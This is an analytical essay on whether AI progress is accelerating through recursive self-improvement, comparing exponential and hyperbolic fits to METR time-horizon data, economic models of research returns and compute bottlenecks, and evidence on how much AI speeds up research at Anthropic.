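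New measurements had already exceeded the S-curve's ceiling when the paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. The leading models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between about three and four hours. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

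Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

H = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve. The base model's inflection point was in November 2024, and reasoning's was forecast for June 2026. Because the components multiply, a new technology can keep total growth close to exponential while an older one levels off. Growth stops when no further technology arrives, so a smooth trend could end without warning. Howes similarly describes economic growth as a series of overlapping bursts.

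The two-part model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about five hours by the end of March 2026, less than a third of Mythos's horizon. The model's projection for 2026 was therefore too low, but this does not refute the general idea of successive technologies, since another breakthrough or further gains from reasoning could account for the difference.

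### A singularity in the number of papers

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* gives a date in 2034 and a countdown precise to the millisecond, both as a joke. The date depends only on one of the post's five measures, the count of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. After a reader found errors in three of the scores for another measure, the MMLU exam, the author corrected them and ran the fit again, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

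The author concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention to them accelerates. The constant rate of improvement does not follow from the fit. For example, the fit used the logarithm of the number of tokens a dollar buys, so a straight line means that number grew exponentially. The paper count rises when researchers adopt a fashionable word, whether or not the models have changed.

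### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of work, independently of the other hours. It completes half of all 69-hour tasks. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the 50% horizon rises tenfold, to 693 hours, but success on one-hour tasks rises only from 99% to 99.9%. In general,

horizon ≈ 0.69 / error rate

If the error rate falls linearly to zero at some date, the horizon follows a hyperbola with q = 1 and becomes infinite on that date. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially and stays finite. Steady progress towards zero errors on a certain kind of task can therefore be enough to produce a singularity in the horizon.

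METR's 50% horizon can become infinite while a model still fails many tasks. This happens when the model's success rate stops falling with task length and stays above 50%. A model that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon.

An online analysis from 2026 produced an almost infinite horizon with a different definition. METR had also recorded how often its human testers succeeded, and the analysis asked up to what length a model was more reliable than they were. It wrote the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), on a task of t minutes as u − v·log₂ t, so v is the drop for each doubling of the length. The curves for the model and the humans cross at

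t = 2^((u − u_h) / (v − v_h))

where the subscript h marks the human values. For GPT-5, u was 4.1 and v was 0.58, against 2.55 and 0.39 for the humans. The crossing point was about four and a half hours, although the humans' own 50% horizon was only 98 minutes.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months. An information criterion favoured a hyperbolic fit for this horizon and an exponential fit for METR's 50% horizon, but the result depended on which models the analyst included. The analysis predicted that AI would beat METR's testers on tasks of every length in about September 2026.

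The crossing point becomes infinite when v equals v_h, meaning the two curves fall equally steeply. Claude Opus 4.5 was close to this point, with a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analysis includes a warning against taking this number seriously. METR's testers had weak incentives, and the fitted human curve gives them only a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded half the time, the same model's horizon would be 36 minutes. The singularity therefore depended on a small difference between two uncertain slopes, and the model's success rate on long tasks was still low.

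An infinite horizon would also apply only to the kinds of tasks in the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Success on long tasks of this kind would not show that a model can choose a good research direction, as the poor results on designing evaluations illustrate.

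Whether the 50% horizon could ever become infinite is disputed. One of AI 2027's forecasters tentatively expects sufficiently advanced AI to have an infinite horizon on a test free of ambiguities and bugs. The objection is that no complex system is perfectly reliable, so a system that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete fewer of the ten-million-year ones. In that case the horizon would be enormous but finite, and a hyperbola fitted to its earlier growth would still have the wrong critical time.

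## Telling feedback from other causes of acceleration in AI data

AI progress can speed up for several reasons. Companies may increase their spending on chips and researchers faster than before. They may switch to a better method, as they did with reasoning models. Or AI may do more of the research that produces the next AI, which would be feedback.

A better method, faster spending and feedback can each bend a capability curve upwards, but they imply different forecasts. A better method may raise the growth rate only once, and faster spending lasts only until the money runs out. Feedback, if strong enough, can keep raising the growth rate without outside help.

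The shape of a curve does not identify the cause of acceleration. In Epoch AI's comparison, smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as a model with a single change of pace. Even the mix of companies can make a series accelerate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI revenue seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth may slow to the field's average now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

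### A model of AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Charles Jones's model of ideas to AI. Let A be the level of software, meaning algorithms and training methods. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. With R for research input and c for a constant, software grows at the rate

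g = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ is the same as in Jones's equation for ideas, and β equals 1 − φ in that equation. So β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software advances.

If research input stays constant, growth slows as A rises. If research input grows at a constant rate n because companies keep hiring and buying chips, software growth settles at a steady λn/β, as it does for ideas in Jones's model. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so

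B = λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic only if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, the explosion follows only if improvements do not become harder to find too quickly.

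In the model, faster growth in spending can also look like feedback. Suppose λ and β are both 0.4 and a company triples its research input every year, so its software improves threefold a year. The company then starts increasing its research input fivefold a year. Software growth rises to 3.6-fold after one year and 4.2-fold after two, and it eventually approaches fivefold. An analyst who compared the growth rates and software levels at the start and end of those two years would estimate B at about 0.1, although no AI had done any research.

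### Estimates of the returns to research

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, studied past progress in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that β is positive. Software progress therefore does not accelerate when research input is constant, and a singularity requires AI to add enough research input to overcome the growing difficulty of further progress.

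The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples each year, based on growth in staff and computing power. The table applies this assumption to the estimates of software progress they collected from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

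| Estimate | Coverage | Improvement per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether fully automated research would accelerate. They also imply very different dates for a singularity. Suppose β is 0.4 and AI takes over all research, on a fixed number of chips, while software is still improving at the estimated rate. If that rate is 2.5-fold a year, there is no singularity. If it is 3.5-fold, the singularity is 14 years away, and if it is tenfold, one year away.

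The growth of research input is uncertain too. If the input had doubled each year instead of tripling, the threefold estimate of software progress would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.

### Compute bottlenecks

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. More generally, if research input rises only in proportion to A^k, the scale effect is

B = kλ − β

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, B is 0.2 when k is 1. If chips limit k to 0.5, B falls to −0.1 and progress slows. The same returns to research can therefore produce either a singularity or a slowdown, depending on how much experiments delay the work.

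Spending shares give a rough estimate of k. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research input rises when that input increases by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI replaced only those researchers, k would be about a third and λ/β would have to exceed about 3, which is higher than any value in the table.

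That calculation could be too pessimistic, because better software may also let the same chips run more experiments. But this helps less if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, and nobody knows how much they have to grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at frontier scale than in small models, which suggests that some of the measured software progress depended on growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which improved algorithms add nothing once they need more training compute than is available. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have more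 chips, and they might have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed.

Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most double its efficiency. An AI that is good at this kind of optimisation would cause a burst of progress that then runs out.

More money could relieve these bottlenecks. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still, so part of the growth in spending may itself be feedback. The link is weak at present because AI companies rely largely on outside investment. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

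### How feedback could begin unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold in a different way. He asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to larger or smaller improvements in later development cycles. This depends on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which is kλ/β in the notation above. Improvements amplify themselves if this number is greater than 1.

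Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In his basic model, a company can speed up progress by spending more without changing the reproduction number. It can also cross the threshold for self-amplification while the extra growth is still too small to notice.

The delay between an improvement and its use in further research also limits the acceleration. If the reproduction number is R_AI and the delay is τ, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ, however much research a company does in the meantime. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double.

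A single company's data may also miss industry-wide feedback. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

### How long it takes to detect a weak hyperbola

Suppose B is 0.1 and the time horizon initially doubles every 131 days, which is METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2023. The growth rate then starts at 1.93 a year, so the singularity is 1/(0.1 × 1.93) = 5.2 years away. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same growth rate.

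| Years from start | Exponential: growth in horizon | Hyperbola: growth in horizon | Hyperbola ÷ exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.05 |
| 1 | 6.9-fold | 8.6-fold | 1.24 |
| 2 | 48-fold | 132-fold | 2.8 |
| 3 | 330-fold | 5,800-fold | 18 |

In the same January release, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480, or about 0.55 to 2.2 times the estimate. A factor of 1.24 is well within that range, so measuring one model after a year cannot show which curve is right.

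Averaging over several models would reduce the random part of the error. If the errors were independent and as large as GPT-5's, averaging about a dozen models measured at the one-year mark would reduce the standard error to half the gap. But METR tests models on the same tasks, so some errors are shared. If METR overestimated human times on day-long tasks by 24% more than on shorter ones, that alone would create the one-year gap, and averaging would not remove it.

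More models would not have got around the 16-hour measurement ceiling either. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the exponential reaches 25 hours after a year and the hyperbola reaches 31 hours, both above the ceiling.

The comparison also assumes that the analyst knows the original trend exactly. In practice, an analyst who sees faster growth will refit the exponential. Suppose the horizon follows the hyperbola for two years and the analyst measures it without error every six months. An exponential that doubles every 104 days stays within 17% of all five measurements, so the analyst could easily conclude that growth was exponential all along, only somewhat faster than the old estimate.

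### Two ways to forecast the next few years

A common forecasting method extends a constant trend and adds random variation estimated from past data. It works well as long as the process stays the same, but it gives too little probability to acceleration if feedback is just beginning, because the past variation comes from a time when feedback was weak or absent. Random deviations also partly cancel out over time, while feedback pushes growth in the same direction every year.

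In the example above, suppose growth has typically differed from the trend by about 30% a year, independently from year to year. The constant-trend forecast then gives a 24% chance that, after one year, the horizon will be at least as long as the hyperbola predicts. That chance falls to 0.8% after two years and to less than one in ten million after three. If B is 0.1, the forecast gives almost no probability to the most likely outcome.

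The alternative is to let growth depend on the level, estimate B from past data and simulate the future with random shocks. This allows for feedback, but it can give far too much probability to a singularity. When Roodman fitted such a model to gross world product, he estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. The median explosion year was 2047, and the probability of no explosion ever was about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability is calculated with the same B throughout history and into the future, which leaves out the possibility that the feedback has stopped, as it did for world population in the 1960s.

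The same model would wrongly predict a singularity after a one-off change of method, as in Garfinkel's example of a single step in growth. Suppose a new training method cuts the doubling time of the time horizon once, from seven months to 131 days. If the horizon is 60 times longer in the second period than in the first, a level-dependent model estimates B at about 0.12 and puts the singularity a little over four years away. Random shocks in the model could move the date earlier or later, but one could not tell from them that the growth rate had changed only once.

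Analysts do better to assign each possibility a probability and update it. An analyst might start with a 20% chance of the hyperbola with B = 0.1 and an 80% chance of the exponential. If the horizon lands exactly on the hyperbola after one year, the hyperbola's probability should rise to only 24%. After a second year on the curve, it should be about 92%. Even then, the analyst would have evidence of acceleration but not of its cause, because faster-growing spending could produce nearly the same curve.

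### How much AI is speeding up research

Direct evidence on the loop has to show how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large this effect must be for acceleration to sustain itself without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They take λ/β to be 1, which means that research input must double each time the level of software doubles. They also estimate that each doubling of software raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, so research input must rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

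One estimate of the actual effect is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with roughly no gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This suggests that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, although the effect per point has probably been growing.

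The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% effect is enough. If engineers' work is a third of research input, the 9% gain in their productivity raises research input by 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates 5 to 10 times.

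#### Reports from researchers

The fourfold gain is also the engineers' own estimate, and such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. In a trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with some of the same developers, AI appeared to save them 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% saved to 9% lost. For newly recruited developers the saving was 4%, also with an interval that included zero. The savings in the repeat trial may be underestimates, because it missed developers and tasks that AI may help most.

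Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective measure. The company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more research. The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, covers the case of a strict bottleneck, in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half the time before AI, making it instantaneous would only double research output. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the extra code contributed little, or that the bottleneck is less strict.

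#### Tasks that AI does by itself

Anthropic's automation index measures how much of its AI research Claude carries out. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. If that work had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would speed up by at most a factor of 1.35, not counting any help Claude gave with the rest. Naam adds that the same data show no research tasks that AI completed fully autonomously.

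Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that the models, without human intervention, completed 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. He concludes that AI is far from doing the weeks-long research that full automation would require.

This is good evidence against imminent full automation but weaker evidence against feedback. A model that often needs correction can still save researchers a lot of time. The success rate could also stay flat because researchers give better models harder tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of judgement in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

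Researchers evidently find the tools useful, because they are using them far more. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Computing power for AI assistants is itself a research input, so some of any acceleration may come from spending more on assistants rather than from the assistants becoming more capable.

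#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). With about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. The noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

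Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

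Anthropic had earlier described the acceleration more cautiously. In its August risk report, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and in September it reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the August report put the factor just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration.

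The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

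*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* interprets METR's estimate as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and suggests that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. But even if AI caused most of the acceleration, the acceleration would not necessarily sustain itself.

Suppose again that λ and β are both 0.4, and that a new AI assistant doubles research input once, on top of its usual growth. The growth rate of software immediately rises by 32%. It then falls as improvements become harder to find, to 18% above the old rate after one year and 11% above it after two. AI would have caused all of the acceleration, but the acceleration would not last. The growth rate would keep rising only if each new generation of AI added enough research input to outweigh the growing difficulty. We can't tell from one year of faster progress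 whether this will happen.

### What to measure

For feedback to sustain an acceleration, kλ must exceed β. This condition identifies the quantities to track, and most of them are missing from public data:

| Measurement | What it would help determine | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in software at constant training compute | λ/β, once research input is known | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year; little data on models since 2024 |
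| Growth in researchers, experimental compute and AI inference, with each one's share of spending | Growth in research input | No public figures for inference's share |
| Research output with newer and older AI models | k | Mostly self-reports |
| Research output after doubling staff, chips or both | Whether compute is a bottleneck | Inconclusive |
| Time from an improvement to its use in research | How fast feedback can grow | Known to the companies |

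A controlled trial would give the best evidence on k, the hardest quantity to measure. As The Decoder points out, METR's expenditure horizon measures what AI can do alone and provides little evidence of how much AI speeds up human researchers.

The trial should compare models several ECI points apart. At the 15% threshold, models one point apart would differ in research productivity by only 15%, which is smaller than the margins of error in METR's trials with developers. Models five points apart would differ by a factor of two. Companies could randomly assign research teams to an older or newer model and measure completed research results instead of lines of code.

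Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to look for bottlenecks. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little, automating their work would not help much either.

Analysts should also track capabilities on more than one kind of task. METR's estimate that the pace doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback could accelerate progress on the narrow skills used to optimise algorithms without accelerating broader abilities or the economy.

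The growth rate would be most informative during a period when companies stop increasing their staff, chips and spending on AI assistants. If spending had driven the acceleration, software progress would start to slow soon afterwards. If progress kept speeding up for several development cycles while those inputs stayed constant, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback.
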